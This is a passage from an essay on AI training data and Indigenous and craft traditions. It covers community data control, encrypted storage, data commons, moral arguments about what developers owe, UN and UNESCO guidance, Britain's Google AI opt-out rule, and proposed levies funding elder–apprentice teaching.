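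A researcher in Kampala can therefore start work without negotiating, while a large company has to talk to the people who gathered the data. But the company could ask a local subsidiary or a friendly university to obtain the data for it. The licence has to cover such arrangements, and somebody has to notice them. Trained models don't come with a list of the recordings they learned from, so a breach may never be discovered. A small data project may also be unable to afford a lawsuit abroad. Some legal help is available, for instance from the *Indigenous Data Law Lab* at New York University's Engelberg Center.

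### Keeping the files at home

The Wiikwemkoong Unceded Territory, an Anishinaabe community of about 4,000 people on an island in Lake Huron, has taken physical possession of its data. In 2025 it installed its own data centre, which holds video of people speaking their language along with health records and administrative files. A flood in 2022 had destroyed some of its digital records, which were stored in various offices at the time. Chan reports that the centre is the size of a single-car garage, with four racks of servers and two cooling fans, and that the community has been moving its information there from a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. It plans a backup centre on the mainland, without which another flood could destroy records again.

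A community's government can have control over AI use without each member having a say. Since installing the centre, Wiikwemkoong has added 700 surveillance cameras and a fleet of drones. Its chief, Tim Ominika, acknowledged "a little bit of resistance" from residents worried about privacy. Members of Waswanipi, a Cree community in northern Quebec, have opposed a proposed local data centre on social media. Quinn (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, reports that the project's supporters think the critics misunderstand its purpose and scale.

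Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network launched in New Zealand in 2026, offers a similar service to communities that do not want to run their own servers. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the data organisation of the country's tribal leaders, runs it as a commercial service for Māori organisations. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, quotes its principal adviser, Erena Mikaere, who says the network encrypts files so that only the people who submit them hold the keys. A crawler or a thief who copied a disk would therefore get unreadable data.

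Encryption has drawbacks too. If a family loses its key, its recordings may be gone for good. Encryption also protects only the copies inside the network. Mikaere says that others hold many old Māori audio and video recordings, and those copies remain under whatever terms their holders set.

### What a crawler would take

These protections would have worked differently from one another for the elder's planting story from 1975, which a crawler copied in 2023. The table assumes the crawler ignores requests to stay away.

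| Protection in place in 2023 | What the crawler gets | Whom the community could hold to account |
|---|---|---|
| Archive follows CARE or OCAP | Whatever the archive has put online | The archive |
| Label on an open web page | The recording, usually without the label | Nobody, in law |
| Licence notice on an open web page | The recording, usually without the notice | The developer, but only through the copyright owner |
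| Signed agreement before anyone can listen | Nothing | Anyone who signed and broke the terms |
| Encrypted community storage | Nothing | Anyone with a key who agreed to terms and broke them |

Labels and notices usually disappear because developers collect the sound file or the main text of a page and discard the menus, icons and footers around it. A label stored inside the file in a standard form might survive, but developers would still have to write software that detects it and excludes the file. They have little reason to do that unless a law requires it.

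Protections that stop crawlers also stop casual readers. A grandchild in another city who searches for the elder's name would find the story if it were on an open page. If the archive requires a signed agreement, the grandchild would learn of the story only if the archive publishes a catalogue entry explaining how to request access.

### Data commons

In a data commons, a community decides together who may use its data, for what purposes and in return for what. Suppose a company asks to train a speech recogniser on a language centre's 200 hours of recordings. A board elected by the centre's members could allow that, forbid the company to imitate any speaker's voice, and charge a fee that pays for apprentices. Running Wolf has suggested something similar, a cooperative that pays communities for their data.

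Such a deal would be hard to end. When an ordinary licence runs out, the licensee stops using the material, but a model trained on the recordings would keep what it had learned from them. The contract would have to require the company to delete the model or retrain it without the recordings. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

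UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, are now promoting data commons for Indigenous languages. They held a meeting in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published the meeting's conclusions a month later. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of designing AI systems, and stress that Indigenous-led projects need lasting support in money, skills and relationships. The conclusions are not binding. AIthropology Lab also points out that a technology company took part in the meeting alongside the communities that should be setting the terms.

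The practical result so far is a training programme. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of workshops and mentoring for five or six teams. An international panel of Indigenous experts chooses the teams from applications made between June and August 2026. Teams must be Indigenous-led and commit to sharing benefits with their communities. They will leave with proposals for funders, so any working commons is still some way off. A broader competition in 2025 drew more than 175 entries, many on Indigenous languages, which suggests that far more groups want help than the programme can take.

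A trade could use the same arrangement. Craft bodies have an advantage over many Indigenous communities because they can film their own makers and settle the copyright beforehand. They are more likely to struggle to find someone to run the commons when the whole trade has forty members.

### Should the data be open or controlled?

People who want more open data argue that communities lose by staying out of AI. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft, Gates Foundation, and Google.org Launch Open Call* (2026), which announces grants for African language projects, warns that speakers of languages missing from AI are shut out of health information, education and financial services. The translation and speech recognition results described earlier partly support this, since both kinds of software generally work better with more data in a language. An open collection also lets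 people outside the community find mistakes in it and build tools that the community had no time to make.

Te Hiku answers that equal access does not bring equal benefit. Most Indigenous people lack the money and engineers to use open technology, so the companies that already have both gain most. At an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly warned that when Māori keep giving their data to organisations that don't care about them, the value of that data leaves the community (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

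Publishing code is much less controversial than publishing recordings. Te Pā Tūwatawata runs on open-source technology, and so does a Māori text-to-speech voice that researchers including Te Taka Keegan built in 2026. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that they needed less than eight hours of good recordings, while engineers usually recommend hundreds. The software can run offline on a single computer, so the recordings never have to leave it. A community can therefore get some useful tools without publishing its data, though Māori has more speakers, funding and engineers than most endangered languages.

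Refusing to share data does not stop outsiders' models from producing poor text in a community's language. Mikaere complains that large models already give wrong answers in Māori and about the Māori world. Better data might correct some of these errors, but it would also make the outsiders' product more attractive to learners who might otherwise choose a Māori teacher or app. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

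How much a refusal achieves depends on what is already online. Whisper could learn some Māori without Te Hiku because other people had put Māori speech on the web. If a language's only recordings are in one archive, developers have no other source, and the community can bargain or say no. It can also open the recordings later, but once it publishes them it can never recall the copies. An undecided community therefore has good reason to keep the files closed at first.

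Waiting can also do harm if the community's own learners cannot access the knowledge. According to Te Hiku's history, when people lock knowledge away for fear of exploitation, their own community may lose access to it and be unable to pass it on.

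## Do AI developers owe anything to the traditions their systems crowd out?

A community's licence binds only the people who agree to it, and the community seldom owns the copyright. Whether AI developers owe such communities anything is therefore mostly a moral question. People who think developers do usually give one of four reasons: developers have caused a loss, they have profited from what others know, a people has a right to control its own heritage, or developers can afford to help when few others can.

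These reasons support different duties. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that a right gives other people duties not to deprive anyone of what it protects, to stop others from doing so, and to help those who have lost it. Stopping others is mainly a government's job. Leaving a restricted recording alone costs a developer little and has a clear limit. Helping an elder to teach costs money and has no obvious limit, so it is harder to show that a developer owes it.

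### Harm

According to the harm argument, developers should prevent or repair the losses they cause. There is good evidence that AI models omit and misdescribe traditions, and fairly good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites. The evidence on how AI affects learners is thin. Faydah Dumarpa of the Philippines' human rights commission told a UN panel in July 2026 that growing reliance on AI and digital access had affected how Indigenous peoples pass on their knowledge, according to a UN transcript. She gave no figures, and her remark covered phones and the internet as well as AI.

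Causing a loss is not always wrong. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who wins a job or a customer takes it from somebody else, and he thought society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. If a chatbot gives farmers better advice than the local expert, the expert loses standing but nobody has wronged him. The developer has a weaker defence if it took the expert's material without asking, or if its system misrepresents what he knows.

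Philosophers call some wrongs of this kind epistemic injustice. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe someone less because of prejudice about who they are. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its own experience. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies both to AI, arguing that models trained mainly on dominant groups' data diminish other groups' voices and cannot interpret their experience.

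The charge of injustice fits these models only loosely. A model that mentions a local grain remedy in one answer out of fifty reflects how often the remedy appears in its training text, and it would treat a rare Swiss remedy the same way. But prejudice and poverty helped decide who got to publish, so a developer that copies those proportions passes on the unfairness. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) goes further and treats the gap between how much people use a language and how little of it is online as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice.

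Kristie Dotson's idea of contributory injustice fits the Tibetan medicine test better. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) summarises it as a wrong in which people have their own ways of interpreting the world, but others force what they say through a dominant framework. Tibetan doctors have the concepts they need, but the models either lacked those concepts or had them and still answered from biomedicine or Chinese medicine.

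W. J. T. Mollema has proposed a stronger term, "generative hermeneutical erasure", for cases in which generative AI suppresses differences between concepts until people lose ways of making sense of life that they used to trust. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that Mollema mostly examines models' answers to questions such as what gives life to the body. Such answers can show that a model ignores a people's concepts, but showing erasure would take evidence that the people had stopped using those concepts.

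Roads, schools and migration endangered most of these traditions long before AI, so a developer can fairly say that it did not cause most of the damage. This reduces what it owes but does not cancel it. Courts in many countries hold that someone who injures a fragile person must pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would have only been bruised. Olivier Elias of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, made a similar point at the July panel, saying that many Indigenous languages have already suffered decades of active suppression and that unreliable AI adds a quieter pressure towards their disappearance.

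The fragile-person rule still requires proof that the defendant caused an injury, and with several causes even perfect data may not settle how much each contributed. Suppose 20 young people a year would learn a village's plant lore if nothing had changed. A new road alone would cut this to 10, chatbots alone would cut it to 16, and both together cut it to 4. Chatbots account for six of the lost learners if the road is counted first, but four if chatbots are counted first. Averaging the two gives five of the 16 lost learners. Dividing those five by market share would make three developers with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the chatbot market responsible for 3, 1.5 and 0.5 learners.

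Courts have accepted rough shares like these. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy had developed cancer but could not tell which company made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The comparison fails in one respect, because the mothers were known to have taken a manufacturer's pills, whereas nobody has yet shown that chatbots have caused any village to lose a learner.

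Waiting for that proof is risky because some losses cannot be repaired. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about the Crow people of the northern Great Plains after the buffalo had gone and the US government had confined them to a reservation. Their idea of courage had depended on hunting and war, so once both were gone, nothing a person did could count as courage in the old sense. No payment or archive could restore that. If the same holds for a village's plant lore, the harm argument better supports taking care beforehand than paying compensation afterwards. At the least, developers that have the records could measure whether people who start using chatbots stop asking knowledge holders.

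### Benefit

The second argument is that a developer that profits from other people's knowledge should help to sustain it, even if the developer has harmed no one. H. L. A. Hart gave the idea a classic form in 1955, arguing that when people restrict their own freedom to run something together, those who gain from it owe them a fair share of the effort. Elders who spend years teaching apprentices maintain knowledge that developers later draw on.

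Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people don't owe anything in return for benefits they never requested. His example was a neighbourhood where residents take turns running entertainment over a public loudspeaker, then expect a day's work from someone who has only overheard it. AI developers are in a different position because they seek out the material, using crawlers to fetch pages, sometimes after a site's owner has asked them not to.

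Another complaint concerns who benefits from how the work is divided. *Insidious by Design* (2026) draws on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who argues that African scholars end up supplying raw experience while the theories come from elsewhere. A related idea from Sally Haslanger's work is epistemic objectification, which means treating a person only as a source of information and not as someone with reasons and a standpoint. Amber Craig warns of a commercial version of this involving Māori data. Hill quotes her prediction that companies will "sell it back to our own people" as lessons about their own knowledge and ancestry.

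Developers can reply that copying knowledge does not use it up. That is true but doesn't answer the argument, which is about who pays to keep the knowledge going. They can also reply that they give a lot back through free chatbots and downloadable models. That depends on whether the tradition's own people can use the product, and speakers of a language that the chatbot handles badly get much less from it than English speakers do.

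A harder problem is that the benefit argument would give the least to the traditions that AI omits. Suppose developers together paid 100 million dollars a year, divided according to each language's share of Common Crawl's pages. English, with 41.06 per cent, would get about 41 million dollars, Tamil 49,000 dollars and Fijian 100 dollars. The Neerugantis, who wrote nothing down, would get nothing, although a chatbot that omits their knowledge may be doing them more harm than it does any English-language publisher. Payment for use therefore can't be the whole answer for oral traditions. A fund that spends according to need would serve them better, but its defenders would have to justify it with one of the other arguments.

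### Rights

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including seeds, medicines, oral traditions and literatures. The right does not depend on proof of harm or profit, so a developer that trained a model on a restricted ceremony would have overridden the people's control even if the model never mentioned the ceremony or made any money.

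The legal scholars Kristen Carpenter, Sonia Katyal and Angela Riley defended this kind of control in their 2009 article *In Defense of Property*. They argued that a people can have duties of stewardship towards its cultural goods, and interests that the law should protect, even when someone else holds the legal title. Te Hiku Media regards its recordings in the same way. Under this approach, the descendants of a recorded elder would have a say that they lack under copyright.

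In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), the anthropologist Michael Brown worried about treating culture as property. Neighbouring peoples exchange ideas all the time, and a rule strict enough to stop a company from using an idea could also stop a rival village, a critic or a historian. A right over every fact a people knows would create this problem, but a right limited to recordings and secrets would avoid most of it. Nobody should need permission to tell a friend that maize does well if planted when a certain shrub flowers, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should need permission to share the same fact.

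Article 31 also does not protect many of the people this matters to, such as British papermakers or builders who know how to make limestone brick. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points to the broader idea of epistemic rights, which concern information, knowledge and truth, and argues that people who design AI systems should take account of cultural diversity. Anyone could hold such rights, but so far they are too vague to show what a developer would owe a mould maker.

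The Declaration gives most of the duties to governments. Article 31 requires states to take effective measures to protect these rights, and Article 39 gives Indigenous peoples a right to financial and technical help from states. A developer asked to fund preservation could therefore fairly reply that this is the government's duty. That reply is a poor defense for taking a community's knowledge, because under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights even where a government fails to protect them. Leaving protection to governments is also awkward because many of them ran schools that punished Indigenous children for speaking their own languages.

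### Capacity

Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument that the ability to help creates a duty to help. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though they didn't push the child and will ruin their clothes. Singer concluded that anyone who can prevent something very bad with little sacrifice ought to do so. Large developers have money, and they can build a speech recogniser for 1,600 languages, which few other organisations can do.

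On its own, this argument applies as much to banks and oil companies as to AI developers, since they have money too. A developer with a spare million dollars might also save more lives by spending it on malaria nets. David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, treats capacity as one of several reasons someone should have to put a bad situation right, alongside having caused it and having gained from it. On his approach, a rich developer that also trained on a people's recordings has more reason to help them than a rich bank does.

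A developer's capacity to help is also weak evidence of what it is good at. It can pay for teaching, but only the knowledge holders can teach people how to make a basket or care for a lake, so an able and generous developer should mostly pay them to do it.

### Leaving, refusing and losing control

Some people leave a tradition because they want a different life. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that cultures grow, change and sometimes wither, and that preserving one artificially can shield it from the forces that kept it alive. Jürgen Habermas similarly opposed conserving cultures as if they were species, because members must be free to reject what they inherit.

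People's freedom to leave a tradition rules out any duty on AI developers to keep up its membership or to have chatbots press teenagers to learn their grandparents' songs. Developers may still have a smaller duty to keep the choice open, since a young person can turn down an apprenticeship only if somebody can offer one. Some people also had little real choice about leaving. The Mapuche parents who stopped passing on their language were trying to spare their children mistreatment at school.

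Other people stay in a tradition but want no record of it. Any duty to support the tradition has to give way to that wish, because an unwanted recording is a kind of taking, however well funded. A developer can still help such a community by paying for teaching that produces nothing a web crawler could collect.

The worry about control applies even when a community welcomes help. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian who directs McGill University's Institute for Indigenous Research and Knowledge, told the July panel that the AI boom has the energy of a gold rush, and that those who supply the money or technical skill make the decisions. In her experience, computer scientists and linguists lead many language projects, with few fluent speakers or traditional experts shaping the work. One way for a company to address this is to start a project and then hand it over. In 2012 Google launched the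 Endangered Languages Project, a website, and passed its management to language organisations, including the First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia.

### What the UN and UNESCO ask

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, seven experts who advise the Human Rights Council, made recommendations to companies in Advice No. 18, an annex to its 2025 study on data. It recommends that companies recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data about them, respect free, prior and informed consent when working with them on AI, and adopt the CARE principles. It also recommends that states hold AI producers and users accountable if they violate intellectual property rights. The experts distinguish data sovereignty, which only Indigenous peoples can exercise, from data governance, which a company or archive can adopt in its own rules. A developer can therefore adopt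 such rules even where nobody has settled who speaks for a people.

The experts say companies "should" recognise data sovereignty and ensure consent, but only "encourage" them to invest in Indigenous-led AI. The study also defines Indigenous data as any information that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Taken literally, that includes newspaper reports and encyclopaedia articles about them.

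The Expert Mechanism returned to AI at its July 2026 session in Geneva. Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku read a statement for a group of Indigenous delegates from Asia, published as the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus's *Panel Discussion on rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said that their languages and oral histories were already being scraped and compiled without consent. Because this knowledge is collective, she said, a people has to decide about it through its own laws, and clicking a box cannot count as consent. The caucus wants companies to prevent any commercial use without collective consent. It also wants secure funding for AI that communities control, though it does not say who should provide the money.

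Governments offered less. In the European Union's *Panel discussion on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delegates supported free, prior and informed consent and Indigenous data governance but made no new commitment. They ended by asking the experts how states could make Indigenous peoples genuine partners. The EU's copyright exception allows use unless owners opt out, which is close to the opposite of prior consent.

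Several speakers wanted a way to seek redress. Dumarpa asked for remedies that Indigenous peoples can actually reach, and Vasily Nemechkin, a legal scholar at Mordovia State University in Russia, proposed a new UN complaints procedure for rights violations involving AI. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said the technology industry should face ethical standards like those in other major industries. A representative of the International Indian Treaty Council raised a more direct harm, one that developers can't blame on older causes. Data centres take water and power from Indigenous territories, and the representative backed a moratorium on building them.

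UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, comes closest to addressing the worry about lost learners. It recommends that governments examine how translation software and voice assistants affect human language, and respond to the risk that endangered languages and local dialects will disappear as people use them less. It also encourages states to use AI to preserve heritage and to involve Indigenous peoples. The United States, home to most of the largest developers, was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is about to leave again.

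### What is binding

None of these documents binds a company. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, Advice No. 18 is advisory, and UNESCO's Recommendation obliges states only to report on what they have done about it. Some treaties do bind states. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their own culture and use their own language. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples, though only about two dozen countries have ratified it.

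Companies have to act on these promises only when a country turns them into domestic law, and the Expert Mechanism notes that many states have not yet done so for the promise of consent. According to Arista, neither Canada nor the United States has a central legal framework for Indigenous data, and the standards non-profits have written to fill the gap are not strictly binding. Mexico is drafting a general law on Indigenous peoples' rights that would cover their own media and training in AI. The rules developers must obey today therefore come mostly from copyright, contracts and, in one important case, competition law.

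The table lists five measures that are in force or under discussion. None of them would bring a tradition new learners automatically.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Argument that best supports it | Would it bring new learners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before training | Few laws require it beyond copyright | Rights | Only if the community makes teaching part of a deal |
| Visible links to sources | Google must provide them in Britain | Benefit and harm | A few, if the link leads to someone who teaches |
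| Opting out of AI summaries | Binding on Google in Britain; Google offers a switch worldwide | Rights | No |
| Payments or levies | Proposed in India; hardly any for oral traditions | Benefit | Yes, if the money pays for teaching |
| Developers' grants and language programmes | Voluntary | Capacity | Sometimes; nobody has counted |

### Consent before training

The duty of consent is a duty not to take material without permission, and the rights argument supports it even if nobody can show a loss. It is easiest to apply to material from a known source. A developer could leave out the websites of community archives unless the community agrees, and the list of such sites would be short compared with 300 billion crawled pages.

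A consent requirement is much harder to apply to everything about a people. Under the Expert Mechanism's broad definition, a developer might need consent to train on a general encyclopaedia's account of the Passamaquoddy. If it could not get an answer, it would drop the page, and the model would be trained on even less about them. Asking properly also takes time. Mexico plans to consult 16,728 communities of 70 peoples about its draft law, an average of about 240 communities per people, so a developer with a letter from one council may not have consulted the people as a whole.

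Refusing to let AI developers use a tradition protects it from misuse but doesn't bring it students. An agreement might do better if it included funding for apprentices, as some supporters of data commons propose. But developers will seldom pay for consent that the law doesn't require them to get.

### Links and opt-outs

Before 2026, most publishers could not keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews without also disappearing from its ordinary results, according to an antitrust complaint to the European Commission described by Columbia Journalism Review. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a new rule. Under its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI, both for training models and for "grounding" (using pages to write or check an answer). Google may not rank a site lower in its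 ordinary results for refusing. The CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so a village dictionary has the same right as a national newspaper.

Google must also publish how it uses this content, report how often people see and click it, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and give readers a way to reach them. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives a deadline of 3 December 2026, with three more months for controls over single pages. Unlike the UN documents, the rule can be enforced with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But it applies only to Google and only in Britain. The CMA also decided against a special complaints procedure for wrong or missing credit, so a community whose story Google attributes to somebody else can flag the error but has no guarantee that it will be corrected.

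*Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google went further than the rule required and made its switch available worldwide on 31 August. The switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google's Discover feed together, so a site has to leave all of them or none. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* confirms that Google includes every site by default, and communities without a webmaster may never learn that they have a choice. Only the site's owner can use the switch, so a family whose grandmother's story is on a museum's website has to ask the museum to opt out.

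Publishers with far more staff than a village dictionary have hesitated to use Google's AI opt-out. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* calls it "a theoretical right", because publishers lacked the figures to judge what they would lose by opting out. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, told Digiday that everyone was holding off until Google supplied click data, according to Abu-Fadel. Google had to give that data to British publishers by 3 December and had not said whether others would get it.

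The opt-out does little to prevent lost visits, since a summary written from other sites would keep readers away from the plant dictionary just as well. Google states in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features, so the dictionary would also lose the few visits that came through the summary's links. The opt-out makes sense for a community that objects to the use itself as a matter of rights, but not for one that wants readers.

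Links are meant to bring those readers, and both the benefit and harm arguments support them. Agarwal and Sen suggest making them much more prominent, since links inside summaries supplied only about 8 per cent of clicks in their experiment. But if the 8 per cent applies to searches with a summary, the links drew about 0.03 clicks per search, and doubling those clicks would recover only 0.03 of the 0.23 clicks that each summary removed.

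Readers who follow a link may also find it little use. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that citing sources is not enough unless users can inspect, interpret and challenge the basis of an answer. Someone who clicks through to an hour of untranscribed speech can do none of these. For a tradition short of learners, a link to a person would be more useful. A summary about hand papermaking could name a workshop that takes trainees, and one about a language could name its evening class. No regulator has asked for this, and it would cost a developer very little. Holders would have to agree first, because some elders may not want strangers visiting them.

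### Payments and levies

Developers already pay some publishers for licences, but Agarwal and Sen warn that these deals favour large publishers over small ones, which can't bargain. Paying for each citation would do little for sites that few summaries cite. The CMA has said it may bring forward further measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers, but it has not set a price.

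Under a levy, the government charges every developer and a fund distributes the money, so nobody has to bargain or prove which model used which story. Many European countries add a small charge to copying devices and pass the money to artists, because they cannot track each private copy. Some African countries charge for commercial use of folklore even though no author owns it. The closest model may be the Cali Fund, which the countries in the UN biodiversity convention launched in 2025. Large companies that profit from digital genetic data should pay it 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, though payment is voluntary. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

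A charge of 0.1 per cent on AI developers' income could pay for a lot of teaching. Suppose developers together earned 100 billion dollars a year and so paid 100 million. An elder and an apprentice who each work 300 hours a year at 30 dollars an hour cost 18,000 dollars, so the fund could support about 5,500 pairs. Ethnologue counts 3,193 endangered languages, so there would be between one and two pairs for each. Administration would take part of the money, and some languages no longer have a speaker able to teach. Even so, developers could afford the charge, and a tenth of it would support more than 500 pairs.

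The moral case for such a levy has to combine two arguments, that developers should pay because they benefit and that a language with no web pages should receive money because it needs support. Critics could reasonably ask why the money should not come from general taxation, given that roads and schools did more damage than chatbots. One practical answer is that governments have been unreliable funders, as the cancelled humanities grants in the United States showed. But a government would have to collect the levy, and one that cuts language grants may be tempted to keep the money.

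What a fund pays for matters as much as how much it collects. A fund that pays for recordings will get them, though many will be untranscribed. Paying for the hours that learners spend with knowledge holders will instead produce learners, and it lets communities that want no record take part.

### Developers' own programmes

Most of what developers now do for small languages is voluntary. In Meta's speech project, the partner communities do much of the work and get a free tool in return. Philosophers use the term "epistemic exploitation" for overburdening marginalised people with the work of explaining. A company that relied on a language's last few fluent speakers to correct its software without paying them would be a clear example.

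Nemechkin told the July panel that in Russia the technology company Yandex works with a national cultural organisation and a government agency on a project covering 21 Indigenous languages, six of which have speech recognition and a synthetic voice. He also described a browser extension that translates the soundtrack of online videos into 15 languages, so that a child could watch ordinary videos in Moksha or Erzya. The extension might do more for daily use of these languages than an archive would if its translations are good, but beginners could not tell whether they are. He gave no figures for accuracy or for how many people had learned anything from either project.

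Local control can make a modest tool more trustworthy. A speaker for the Inuit Circumpolar Council described a news outlet in Greenland that trained its own translation software on its articles in Greenlandic. Fluent journalists wrote the training text and could presumably judge the output, whereas the Greenlandic Wikipedia lacked fluent writers and reviewers. At the same session, a delegate for the Khanty, Mansi and Nenets peoples said that AI should strengthen the work of speakers and teachers, not replace them.

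Grants fit the capacity argument best, and they share its weakness. The giver chooses whom to help, for how long and on what conditions, and can stop when priorities change. A developer could reduce its control by committing money for ten years, letting a board of knowledge holders spend it, and claiming no rights in anything they record. It could also publish how many learners each programme started with and how many were still learning three years later, which none of these companies seems to report.
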